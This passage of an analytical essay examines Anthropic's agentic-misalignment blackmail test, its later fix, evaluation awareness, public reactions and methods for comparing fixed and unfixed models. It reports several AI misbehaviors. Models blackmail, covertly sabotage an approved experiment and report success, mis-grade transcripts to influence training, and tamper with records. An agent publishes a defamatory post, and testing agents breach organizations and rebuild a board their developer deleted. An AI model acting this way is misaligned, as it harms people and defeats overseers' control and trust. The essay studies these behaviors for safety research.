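Seven percent is a better estimate than zero of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in that scenario if it believed the scenario was real. The estimate is uncertain, because suppressing an internal pattern may affect the model in other ways and researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found. The rate is still low enough to suggest that the training had a real effect, at least in this scenario.

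Haiku 4.5 is a weaker case. Anthropic says that no model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, but Haiku 4.5 is one of the two models trained on honeypot examples. In a passage of its system card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic withheld the full results for the suite because it did not trust them to represent real extreme situations. Haiku 4.5 had often said that it recognized the test, and had probably recognized it on other occasions without saying so. Anthropic's later summary reports perfect scores since Haiku 4.5 but does not mention that the company had doubted the first of them.

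In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. The company says this has had only modest effects on behavior so far.

Evaluation awareness also casts doubt on the original warning. The Sonnet 4.5 system card suggests that earlier models may have recognized that the tests were fictional and "played along." This fits quite well with the diagnosis that Claude 4 took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story. If that diagnosis is right, some of the 96% came from the model continuing the story, and the rate might have been lower in a situation that seemed real. A sceptic can fairly use this against the harm claim, but an agent that is really in charge of a company's email could also mistake its situation for a story.

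### A new search in the summer of 2026

Thirteen months after the original study, Lynch and colleagues published the results of a new search for agentic misalignment in models from six developers. They wrote scenarios that might occur in real deployments and ran them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and colleagues of the model being tested. They then read the transcripts for signs of serious misbehavior. They looked for different failures rather than rerunning the blackmail scenario, and found four kinds.

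- **Covert sabotage.** A model working as a research agent at an AI company objected to an approved experiment. It secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, and reported that everything had gone well.
- **Assisting fraud.** A model helped the founder of a failing startup mislead investors about a payment to himself, and changed the company's records to hide it.
- **Motivated mislabeling.** A model with the job of grading another model's behavior gave a grade it knew to be wrong, because it disliked what the correct grade would be used for.
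- **Coaching a whistleblower.** A model that its managers had told to drop a safety concern, and whose own messages to outsiders had failed, supplied a nervous employee with evidence and helped her word a public question.

The fraud case is not agentic misalignment in the strict sense, because the model was mostly obeying a harmful request. In the other three cases, the model acted on its own motives against the people it worked for.

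Lynch and colleagues then ran three of the scenarios 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models, and had another AI model, GPT-5.5, classify the outcomes. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each model misbehaved. In an "open" intervention, the model blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open intervention | Tampering with financial records | Leaking confidential information |
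|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not run | not run | 13 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
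| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid its actions in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs combined, although all of them sometimes intervened openly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked most often that the scenario might be a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to show that suspecting a test made it behave worse.

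Twenty runs can show that a model does something repeatedly, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. Misbehavior in 11 of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time.

The search for failures is a bigger problem for comparing models. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were deliberately looking for interesting failures and kept adjusting each scenario against particular models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for sabotage, and largely Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for fraud. A low rate may therefore mean only that nobody had found a version of the scenario in which that model would misbehave. The table gives some support to this warning, because the order of the models changes completely from one column to the next.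 Grok 4.3 intervened in only 3 of 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, fewer than any model except Claude Opus 4.7, but tampered with the records in 19 of 20 runs in the fraud scenario.

The mislabeling experiment is cleaner because the researchers could change one sentence and leave everything else the same. They showed the grading models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to work on a surveillance system. The correct grade was "non-compliant." They told some graders that transcripts with this grade would serve as examples of what future models should not do. When told this, the five Claude models they tested gave the wrong grade in 62% to 86% of cases, while four models from other companies did so in 1% to 14%.

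The researchers next reversed the consequence, so that a grade of "compliant" would discourage the behavior. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74% to 3%. This makes confusion about the task an unlikely explanation, and the models often mentioned the effect on training in their written reasoning. A stricter definition of "compliant" greatly reduced the errors, as did an option to decline to grade. Some Claude models still gave the wrong grade when they could have declined, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 27% of cases.

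The comparison between companies is again unfair to Claude. All the transcripts showed a Claude model defending values that Claude models tend to hold, and the researchers did not search as hard for issues that might sway a GPT or Gemini grader.

By Anthropic's account, every Claude model in these experiments would have scored zero for blackmail. That score did not predict how they would grade transcripts or how often they would overrule a research team. The Claude models never committed covert sabotage, and they tampered with financial records less often than most of the other models. This fits the view that the fix carried over to some new situations, though it plainly did not carry over to all of them.

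The failures that remain in Claude also differ from the one in the 2025 study, where models harmed a person to protect their own existence or goals. In the mislabeling and whistleblowing scenarios, Claude models broke the rules for what they took to be good reasons. Teaching a model to reason about ethics could conceivably make this kind of failure more likely by giving it firmer moral opinions to act on. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether the new training contributed to these failures. The constitution tells Claude to object openly or refuse in such cases, and they count an open refusal as acceptable.

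Their results also can't show how much the fix helped. Every Claude model they tested came after it, and they searched until they found failures, which a determined search might find in any model. Measuring the fix's effect would require running a model without it, such as Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, through the same four scenarios.

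## Whether the fixed finding came to be seen as a false alarm

Anthropic explained its fix for the blackmail behavior in May 2026, but its system cards had shown better scores since late 2025. People who dismissed the study before those scores were published must have had reasons other than the fix, so the dates help to separate the prevention paradox from ordinary scepticism.

### Reactions from 2025 to 2026

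People argued about the blackmail test as soon as Anthropic described it. In late May, a column in Fortune (2025) listed reactions to the result, including "scary," "crazy" and "wild." The columnist's own word was "transparent." She wanted more such disclosures from every AI company, but wondered whether the backlash would discourage other developers from making them.

Critics objected to the test's design and to Anthropic's reasons for publicizing it. The 2025 article *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* criticizes the researchers for telling the model that it had already tried ethical approaches and failed, which left manipulation as the only apparent option. The article compares this to teaching someone chess using only checkmate positions. It also cites Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab, who noted that some critics regarded Anthropic's safety disclosures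 as "spin" to make its newest model look more capable.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and was criticizing the company's warnings in general.

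He turned to the blackmail study in April 2026, when he was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said on television that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a "headline-grabbing result," in a setup where blackmail was the only logical outcome. He said the model was following instructions, not scheming. He called the study irresponsible and added that nobody had observed "this behavior in the wild" in the year since its release. Anthropic didn't publish its account of the fix until a month later, and he didn't mention the improved scores.

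Coverage of the May account was different. *Anthropic finds answer*, Bölling's article for the German technology site heise, described the problem as solved and cited Anthropic's claim that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had passed the test. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) also said that Anthropic had addressed the behavior. Neither article mentions evaluation awareness or the failures in Anthropic's broader tests of a model with a near-zero blackmail score.

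Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Thubron called this explanation an excuse. Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's post with "So it was Yud's fault?" and a laughing emoji, then added "Maybe me too." "Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Musk had also warned about AI for years.

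Musk joked that the people who warned about the problem had caused it. If that were literally true, their warnings would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is the opposite of the prevention paradox, and the behavior would still be real. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments suggest that stories about AI affect how a model behaves, but they don't single out essays by people who worry about AI.

In July 2026 Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, and Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, argued that AI warnings since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had not come true. By August the quarrel between David Sacks and Anthropic had moved on to regulation. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a "DMV for AI," referring to the state offices that license drivers in the US. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that plenty of industries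 thrive despite safety regulation. By then Amodei was defending the way his company talks about risk.

### Four reasons for doubt

These reactions contain four possible reasons to think the warning was a false alarm: the developer fixed the problem, the researchers contrived it, nothing happened afterwards, or the people giving the warning had a motive to exaggerate.

| Reaction | Date | Reason given for doubting the warning |
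|---|---|---|
| *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* | 2025 | Contrived; some critics also saw a motive |
| Sacks on X | October 2025 | Motive |
| Sacks on Fox Business | April 2026 | Contrived; nothing happened; motive |
| Bölling and Thubron | May 2026 | None, though both report the fix |
| Saxe and Jeffries | July 2026 | Nothing happened |

Doubt about the original finding is a case of the prevention paradox only if it depends on the fix, and nobody in the table expressed that kind of doubt. Bölling and Thubron reported the fix without concluding that the original result had been exaggerated, and Thubron still called the behavior "highly concerning." This is a small group of professional writers and people quoted by reporters, and ordinary readers may have reasoned differently. But if the paradox had been a common response to this study, it should have appeared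 in at least one of the best-known dismissals.

A subtler version of the paradox may be at work. If the fix was the reason Sacks had no real cases of blackmail to cite, he could have made the same mistake as the forgetful onlooker in the Bayes' rule example.

Anthropic's new training probably wasn't the main reason for the absence of reported blackmail. The first models with that training came out in the autumn of 2025, months after the study, and people went on using older ones. Bölling also gives blackmail rates of 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's training changes did not affect either model. These models are comparison cases, as Italy was for Y2K. The absence of reported blackmail among their users is fair evidence against predictions of a wave of it in 2025, though Anthropic had made no such prediction.

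It is much weaker evidence against the worry about later, more independent agents, because few models in 2025 controlled a company's email while also facing replacement and having a secret to exploit.

### Whether the test was contrived

The charge that the researchers contrived the result would be just as strong if Anthropic had never fixed anything. It is also partly right, and Anthropic had conceded much of it in advance. In passages of the 2025 study that Willison quotes, the researchers say that their artificial prompts put many important facts right next to each other. They compare this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on the wall in the first act of a play has to go off later. A model trained on stories might well treat a conveniently placed affair as a detail it is supposed to use.

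If Sacks's figure of 200 iterations is accurate, the high blackmail rate could have come from a rare kind of scenario. Suppose a model would turn to blackmail in only one invented scenario out of 200. Researchers who tried 200 unrelated scenarios would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that produced blackmail, and could then run it a hundred times and report a rate of 96%. That rate would accurately describe the scenario they found, but it would be almost no evidence of how common such scenarios are. The real process was presumably less random, since people who revise a prompt build on the last attempt, which makes finding a bad scenario easier still.

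A long search weakens any inference from the 96% figure to everyday use, but not the claim about the scenario itself. People in most fields look for rare faults this way, and Lynch and colleagues found their failures this way in 2026.

Two other results count against the view that the study was just a trick. Models from several developers blackmailed at high rates in the same scenario, which would be surprising if the prompt had worked only by exploiting a quirk of Claude. Willison also quotes the researchers' finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the deployment was real. A model that was only playing along with an obvious fiction should have done the opposite. But what a model writes about its situation may differ from how it internally represents that situation, so this finding doesn't rule out the role-playing explanation that Anthropic's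 own researchers later gave.

Sacks's claim that the model was following instructions is harder to accept as worded, because nobody instructed it to blackmail anyone. According to Thubron, Anthropic did ask Claude Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and the scenario ruled out most honorable ways to survive. It would be fairer to say that the model came up with the threat itself after the researchers gave it a goal and an opportunity.

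### Whether the warners had a motive

Some evidence about motive comes from Anthropic itself. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted a result it could take to policymakers, one "visceral enough to land with people," so that the risk of misalignment would seem real to those who had never considered it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

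A critic can reasonably take this as an admission that the researchers chose the scenario for its effect on an audience. That reading fits the office affair and the looming shutdown rather well. It also affects how much a reader should infer from newspapers covering this scenario rather than a duller one. But the researcher did not say that anyone had falsified a result, and other people can run the same test on the same models. A motive to persuade is a good reason to check a finding, but it doesn't show whether the finding is correct.

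Y2K suppliers had a motive too, and some of them exaggerated, but that did not make the date fault any less real.

The charge of bad motives also doesn't depend on whether a fix worked. Sacks made it seven months before Anthropic explained its fix. Still, it could damage trust in the next warning more than the prevention paradox would. Someone who overlooked a fix might change their mind on learning of it, but someone who thinks the company gave the warning out of self-interest will probably discount news of the fix too, since it comes from the same company.

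### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

People who say that AI researchers raise false alarms often cite GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version over concerns about misinformation and other misuse. It released the full version that November, after studying the matter. No disaster followed, and the phrase "too dangerous to release" became a standing joke. Technology columnist Kevin Roose said while moderating a panel in December 2024 that people were starting to discount predictions of danger because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world."

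GPT-2 is a poor example of the prevention paradox because delaying its release didn't change the model. After November 2019, anyone could download it without any new protection, so the years that followed are a fair test of whether it was very dangerous, and it seems not to have been. That doesn't show the delay was a mistake, since OpenAI could not know in February how people would use the model, and waiting nine months to find out had fairly few downsides.

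*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, defends such warnings in general and uses the example of a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the dose is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient then laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because each warning was that this dose *might* be the dangerous one.

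The essay uses arithmetic to show how much a string of safe outcomes should count. In one example, two theories start out equally likely. The first gives each new step a 2% chance of disaster, and the second gives it none. Three safe steps lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to about 48.5%. A warner who makes much stronger claims should lose trust much faster. Someone who gave equal weight to a forecaster's 90% and their own estimate of practically zero would start with an estimate of about 45%, which should fall to 0.09% after three safe rounds.

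This defense doesn't depend on anything having been fixed. The patient survived the first three doses because they were harmless, and the doctor did nothing to make them so. The defense's answer to the objection that "nothing happened" is that the danger lies further ahead, whereas the prevention paradox's answer is that somebody averted the danger. People who defend AI warnings sometimes use whichever reply is convenient, but if the danger is still ahead, safety work deserves no credit for the lack of harm so far.

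The essay's reply works only for dangers that are bound to arrive eventually, such as a drug's toxicity at some dose, a limit its author partly acknowledges. The author thinks powerful AI is like that, and finds it hard to believe that AI will still be unable to hack important systems in 2500. Someone can accept this and still doubt that AI models will turn on the people using them. For that person, warnings about misaligned AI are more like those of the essay's pundit, who predicts dictatorship before every election although nothing makes the danger grow from one election to the next. The reply also covers only warnings that came with a modest probability, and many AI warnings came with no number.

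Other defenders say the charge of crying wolf is weak because critics can seldom name a specific prediction that failed. Critics often name proposals instead, such as a call to regulate every model above some level of computing power. But someone can propose a precaution without predicting disaster if it isn't adopted, just as people buy fire insurance without predicting a fire. One of these defenders asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and judged that none of the replies qualified. The search was informal, its standard was demanding, and the people who saw the request were mostly sympathetic. It did turn up some real embarrassments, including activists' demands to delete fairly small models and proposals with thresholds that now look much too low.

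The same defender said that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within about ten years of early 2025, it would be fair to say that the people warning about it had cried wolf. This deadline makes the warning falsifiable, unlike the doctor's advice or the blackmail study.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

Sacks said in April 2026 that nobody had seen this behavior in the wild. Two months earlier, an AI agent had publicly attacked a man who stood in its way.

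Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Its volunteers had been struggling with a flood of poor AI-written contributions and had made a rule that every submission must involve a human who understands the code. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's account, in which he says the agent searched the internet for his personal information, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact.

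The post is dated 11 February, and Willison wrote about it the next day. The agent was running on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model tools and broad permissions and lets it work by itself. Willison noted that some readers doubted how independent the agent had been, since anyone can prompt an agent to write an angry post and then blame the machine.

The evidence mostly favors Shambaugh's view that the agent acted alone. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's own site, The Shamblog, reports that the agent was active on the code-sharing site GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. In a post summarized in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said that he had neither ordered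 the attack nor read it before publication. His messages to the agent were short, such as "Respond how you want." Shambaugh believes him and puts the chance that a human was posing as the agent at 5%, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

The operator had also written a personality file for the agent, with instructions to hold strong opinions, push back and not let humans bully it. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the rule "Don't be an asshole". It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training, though a sceptic in Sacks's position could still say that this agent too was acting out its instructions. People often give agents bossy personalities, so an operator writing a few careless sentences is a realistic condition, unlike a scenario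 refined over 200 drafts.

Lynch and colleagues call the incident a real-world warning sign and describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into accepting the code. It differs from the blackmail scenario because the agent was not trying to avoid a shutdown, and it published its accusations immediately instead of threatening to. Sacks's statement therefore still holds if "this behavior" means blackmail by a model trying to avoid replacement, but not if he meant harmful action by an agent against a person who obstructs it, which is the danger the study was about.

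The incident doesn't support the 2025 demonstration's scenario claim, which concerns particular models in a particular test. It gives some support to a general form of the harm claim, because a real user gave an agent the access to do damage, nobody was watching, and the agent damaged a real person's reputation. About a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy took the agent's side. The incident can't show that Claude Opus 4, left unfixed, would have blackmailed anyone. It only weakly supports the method claim, because the operator switched between models from several companies and nobody has established which one wrote the post or how its developer had trained it.

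### The intrusions of July 2026

More serious cases emerged that summer, all of which either happened after Sacks spoke or were not yet public when he did. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

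Scientific American reported more details from a security conference in August. The agents had turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board, and used it for weeks to share stolen credentials, break-in methods and assignments. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board. The agents set up another by a different method and carried on.

Other developers also had incidents to disclose. According to the same report, Meta had mistakenly given one of its models internet access during a test, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from Mythos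 5 ran on 15 systems. In *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Reuters (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic dated the earliest of its breaches to April, the same month Sacks said that nobody had seen such behavior in the wild. Nobody outside the company could have contradicted him. Companies also kept some Y2K failures quiet. In both cases, whether a year appears free of incidents depends on what organizations have noticed and chosen to report.

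The intrusions support the general harm claim more strongly than the matplotlib case does, because the victims were real organizations and the usual barriers failed. They provide no evidence about blackmail. They also happened during hacking tests, where the developer wants the model to attack something. A model that reaches a real company because somebody connected a practice network to the internet may be doing roughly what its testers asked, in the wrong place. This explanation best fits the Anthropic and Meta cases, where the developers described mistakes in their own setups, but it does not fit well with the agents that rebuilt a forbidden message board after OpenAI had deleted it.

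The OpenAI agents are the best evidence here for the method claim, because they pursued a better score by means their developer had tried to block. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 matter because they came after Anthropic's fix. Someone who concluded in May that the problem was solved would have been right about the blackmail scenario but badly mistaken about harmful behavior by agents in general.

None of these events proves that the 2025 warning was correct in detail, but they make it hard to keep saying that nothing happened. They also make the prevention paradox harder to find in this case, because the paradox requires an uneventful outcome and 2026 was eventful.

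### What surveys have and haven't measured

Opinion polls on AI mostly measure how worried people are. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (September 2025) reported that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The rise suggests that people haven't stopped listening, but it doesn't measure what they think of warnings. For example, a person can worry about losing a job to AI and still consider the blackmail study a publicity stunt.

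No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both whether people think a particular AI warning was exaggerated and whether they know the developer fixed the problem. So the prevention paradox has not been measured directly for AI. Roose's remark that people were discounting the predictions was one journalist's impression, and the reactions collected above are anecdotes.

A survey experiment could supply the measurement. All participants would read the same short account of the blackmail study. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups:

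1. One group reads nothing more.
2. One reads that no such blackmail came to light in the following year.
3. One reads that the developer retrained the model and that it now passes the test.
4. One reads about both the quiet year and the retraining.

Everyone would then estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the original model would have harmed someone if nobody had changed it.

The important comparison is between people who read only about the quiet year and people who also read about the retraining. Both groups should lower their estimates, but the second group should lower theirs less, because the retraining could also explain the quiet. If the two groups give the same estimates, people are ignoring the fix, which is the prevention paradox in its plainest form. If people who read only about the retraining give lower estimates than people who read nothing more, the fix itself is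 making the warning look exaggerated. The researchers should also ask participants how well they think the retraining worked, because those who believe it did nothing can reasonably ignore it.

If individual estimates vary by about 25 points, roughly 400 people per group, or about 1,600 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. A second questionnaire a month later would test whether people forget the fix sooner than they forget the alarm, which a single sitting can't show. The study would then need a larger starting sample, since some participants won't return.

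Researchers should also ask people who had already heard of the blackmail study, in an open question, why they do or don't take it seriously, and sort the answers into the four reasons. This would show how often people mention the fix unprompted. It could not show that knowing about the fix changes anyone's mind, because people who follow AI closely enough to know about it differ from other people in many ways. Polls before and after May 2026 would have helped, but nobody seems to have run the first one.

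## Measuring what an unfixed model would do

A model is a file of numbers, so anyone who keeps the file can run the model again years later. Y2K engineers could not rerun 1 January 2000 across society with the repairs left out. A developer can use an old model it has kept as an unfixed baseline, meaning a model or training run that lacks the fix and goes through the same tests as the fixed one.

### Keeping the model and the test

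In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons is that researchers still have a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones. Another is that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic hoped that gentler retirement arrangements would make this less likely, so the promise is also a small part of the fix for that misbehavior.

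Preserving a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can use them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi relays the objection that Anthropic's promise to keep the weights ends if the company shuts down, and suggests that it arrange for someone else to take over. Outsiders also have no right to run a preserved model. A third-party list, *Anthropic models*, shows Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as retired. If that is right, independent researchers now need Anthropic's help to repeat the 2025 blackmail test on those models.

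Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were fond of the model's character, and it hasn't promised to do the same for other models. Keeping a model with a famous failure available would be at least as useful to researchers.

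Researchers also need to preserve the test. To repeat the blackmail study exactly, they need the emails, the model's standing instructions, the tools it could use and the settings that control how much its answers vary. They also need the grader, which is often another AI model that may be retired. If a new grader is stricter, the measured misbehavior rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed. Keeping the original transcripts mostly solves this problem, because the new grader can regrade the old runs.

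### Old and new models side by side

The simplest comparison is to run the old and new models through the same scenario. Before trusting the result, researchers should check that the old model still misbehaves as often as it did originally, because a rebuilt scenario can differ from the original in ways that nobody notices.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they tried to predict how new models would behave in real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the misbehavior in these replies with what happened after release. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000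 replies from GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were now the same as in real use, so any remaining gap came mainly from the replay software. That software caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

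Researchers also need enough runs. A fall from 96% to zero is obvious after a few dozen, but it takes about 480 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 22% to 15%.

Even a perfect rerun can't show which change improved the new model. Kutasov and colleagues say that between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic made many ordinary improvements to its training data, practice tasks and rewards, and also used methods it had developed in response to the blackmail finding. If the ordinary improvements would have removed the behavior anyway, the people who gave the warning deserve less credit for the improvement, although the warning could still have been true.

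### Training a copy without the fix

To isolate the effect of a fix, a developer can train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one gets the fix. Kutasov and colleagues did this with four copies of a smaller Claude model. The baseline copy had only general training, mostly on harmless tasks such as math and coding. The other three first trained on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and then on one of three sets of examples. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning for harmless behavior. The copies that behaved better before this last stage still behaved better after it.

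The baseline copy also improved during reinforcement learning. Anyone who had tested a single copy before and after all of its training would have credited the documents with some of that improvement, a mistake that comparing the copies avoids.

Developers can also leave out part of a fix to see which parts matter. Kutasov and colleagues produced their advice conversations in several steps. When they skipped the step in which Claude revised the users' questions, the resulting model misbehaved in 2% of runs, within the margin of error of the full version. Skipping the step in which Claude rewrote the answers removed most of the benefit. These results are good evidence about e in the test because they come from a controlled comparison, not from a year without incidents.

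Leaving out one part of a fix can mislead researchers if the parts overlap. Kutasov and colleagues found that their methods added to one another, but elsewhere two methods might each be enough alone. Removing either one would then make no difference, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that both were useless. Training another copy without any of the fix guards against this.

Expense is the main obstacle to training an unfixed model for comparison. A developer can save money by branching off from a partly trained model, but saves less when the fix comes early in training, because the branch must start before it. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. A small unfixed model may therefore be a poor guide to what a much larger one would have done.

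### Other developers' models

Testing other companies' models costs far less than a new training run. Willison reproduces the 2025 blackmail rates for four of them, each from 100 runs. Besides the rates already given for Gemini and GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta blackmailed in 80% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. If later models from those companies still blackmailed while Claude's rate fell to zero, that would be evidence that Anthropic's fix caused the drop, rather than some general change in how companies train models.

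Suppose instead that Claude's rate fell from 96% to zero while another company's fell from 80% to 60%. The simplest reading is that industry-wide changes explain about 20 points of Claude's fall and the fix explains the rest. This assumes that the other company didn't benefit from the fix, but it could have. Anthropic has published its methods, and Kutasov and colleagues hope that other developers will use them. Companies also collect much of the same text from the internet, including articles about the blackmail study. Some developers train their models on the output of other companies' models, which could pass on good behavior unintentionally.

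If Anthropic's fix has spread to another company, that company's models are less useful for comparison, just as Italy may have been a less useful comparison for Y2K. Some of their improvement came from the fix, so treating all of it as improvement that would have happened anyway makes the fix look less important than it was. Models trained before the fix became public avoid most of this problem, which is another reason to keep old weights from every developer.

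### New scenarios and new failures

A held-out evaluation can show whether a fix helps beyond the original scenario only if the unfixed model is also tested on it. If the fixed model never misbehaves in a new scenario, the fix may have worked, or the unfixed model may not have misbehaved there either.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to develop fixes for ten kinds of misbehavior and tested the results in stages. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but never knew about another that the researchers had set aside. This hidden benchmark differed from the others in scenarios, subject or format. For example, when the misbehavior was obeying instructions planted in a document, the agents worked with simple text tasks, while the hidden benchmark had the model use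 tools.

The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. Some methods will have scored well on it by luck, so it could no longer serve as independent evidence about the ones chosen. They therefore made the final check with Petri, the tool that Lynch and colleagues used for their search in 2026, and tested the unfixed models with it too. The fixed models did better for almost every kind of misbehavior and every length of conversation. Chen and colleagues also found that improvements made on only one benchmark did not carry over. A developer who fixes a single published scenario should expect the same problem.

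A fresh search can find failures that nobody thought to test for. Automated auditing of OpenAI's replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But to compare models fairly, researchers should put equal effort into finding scenarios where the old model fails and scenarios where the new one fails, freeze the wording of both sets, and then run both models on every scenario. Lynch and colleagues searched only models that came after the blackmail fix, and kept adjusting scenarios until some of those models failed. They also want researchers to build fixed, shared scenarios that favor no developer.

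### Rebuilding the failure on purpose

If the old weights are gone, researchers can try to reproduce the failure by training a model in the way they suspect caused it and seeing whether it appears. Safety researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

Kutasov and colleagues used document training that resembles a method from Anthropic's earlier work with such models. They showed that training on stories about well-behaved AIs makes a model less likely to misbehave. To test their explanation of the blackmail more directly, they could train one copy of the model on stories in which AIs betray people and another on the same amount of fiction without AIs. If the first copy blackmailed more often, that would show that such stories can cause the behavior.

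Reproducing a flaw in a model organism would not prove that the same training caused it in Claude Opus 4, since different kinds of training can lead to the same behavior. A model organism also can't show how often the original model would have misbehaved, because researchers decide how strongly to train the flaw into it. Model organisms are best for testing a proposed cause or checking whether a fix works on a known flaw.

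### What a zero score supports

Fixed models often score zero, and how much that proves depends on the number of runs. Lynch and colleagues express the uncertainty with a Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates that fit the result. If a model misbehaves in none of n runs, the top of the 95% interval is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

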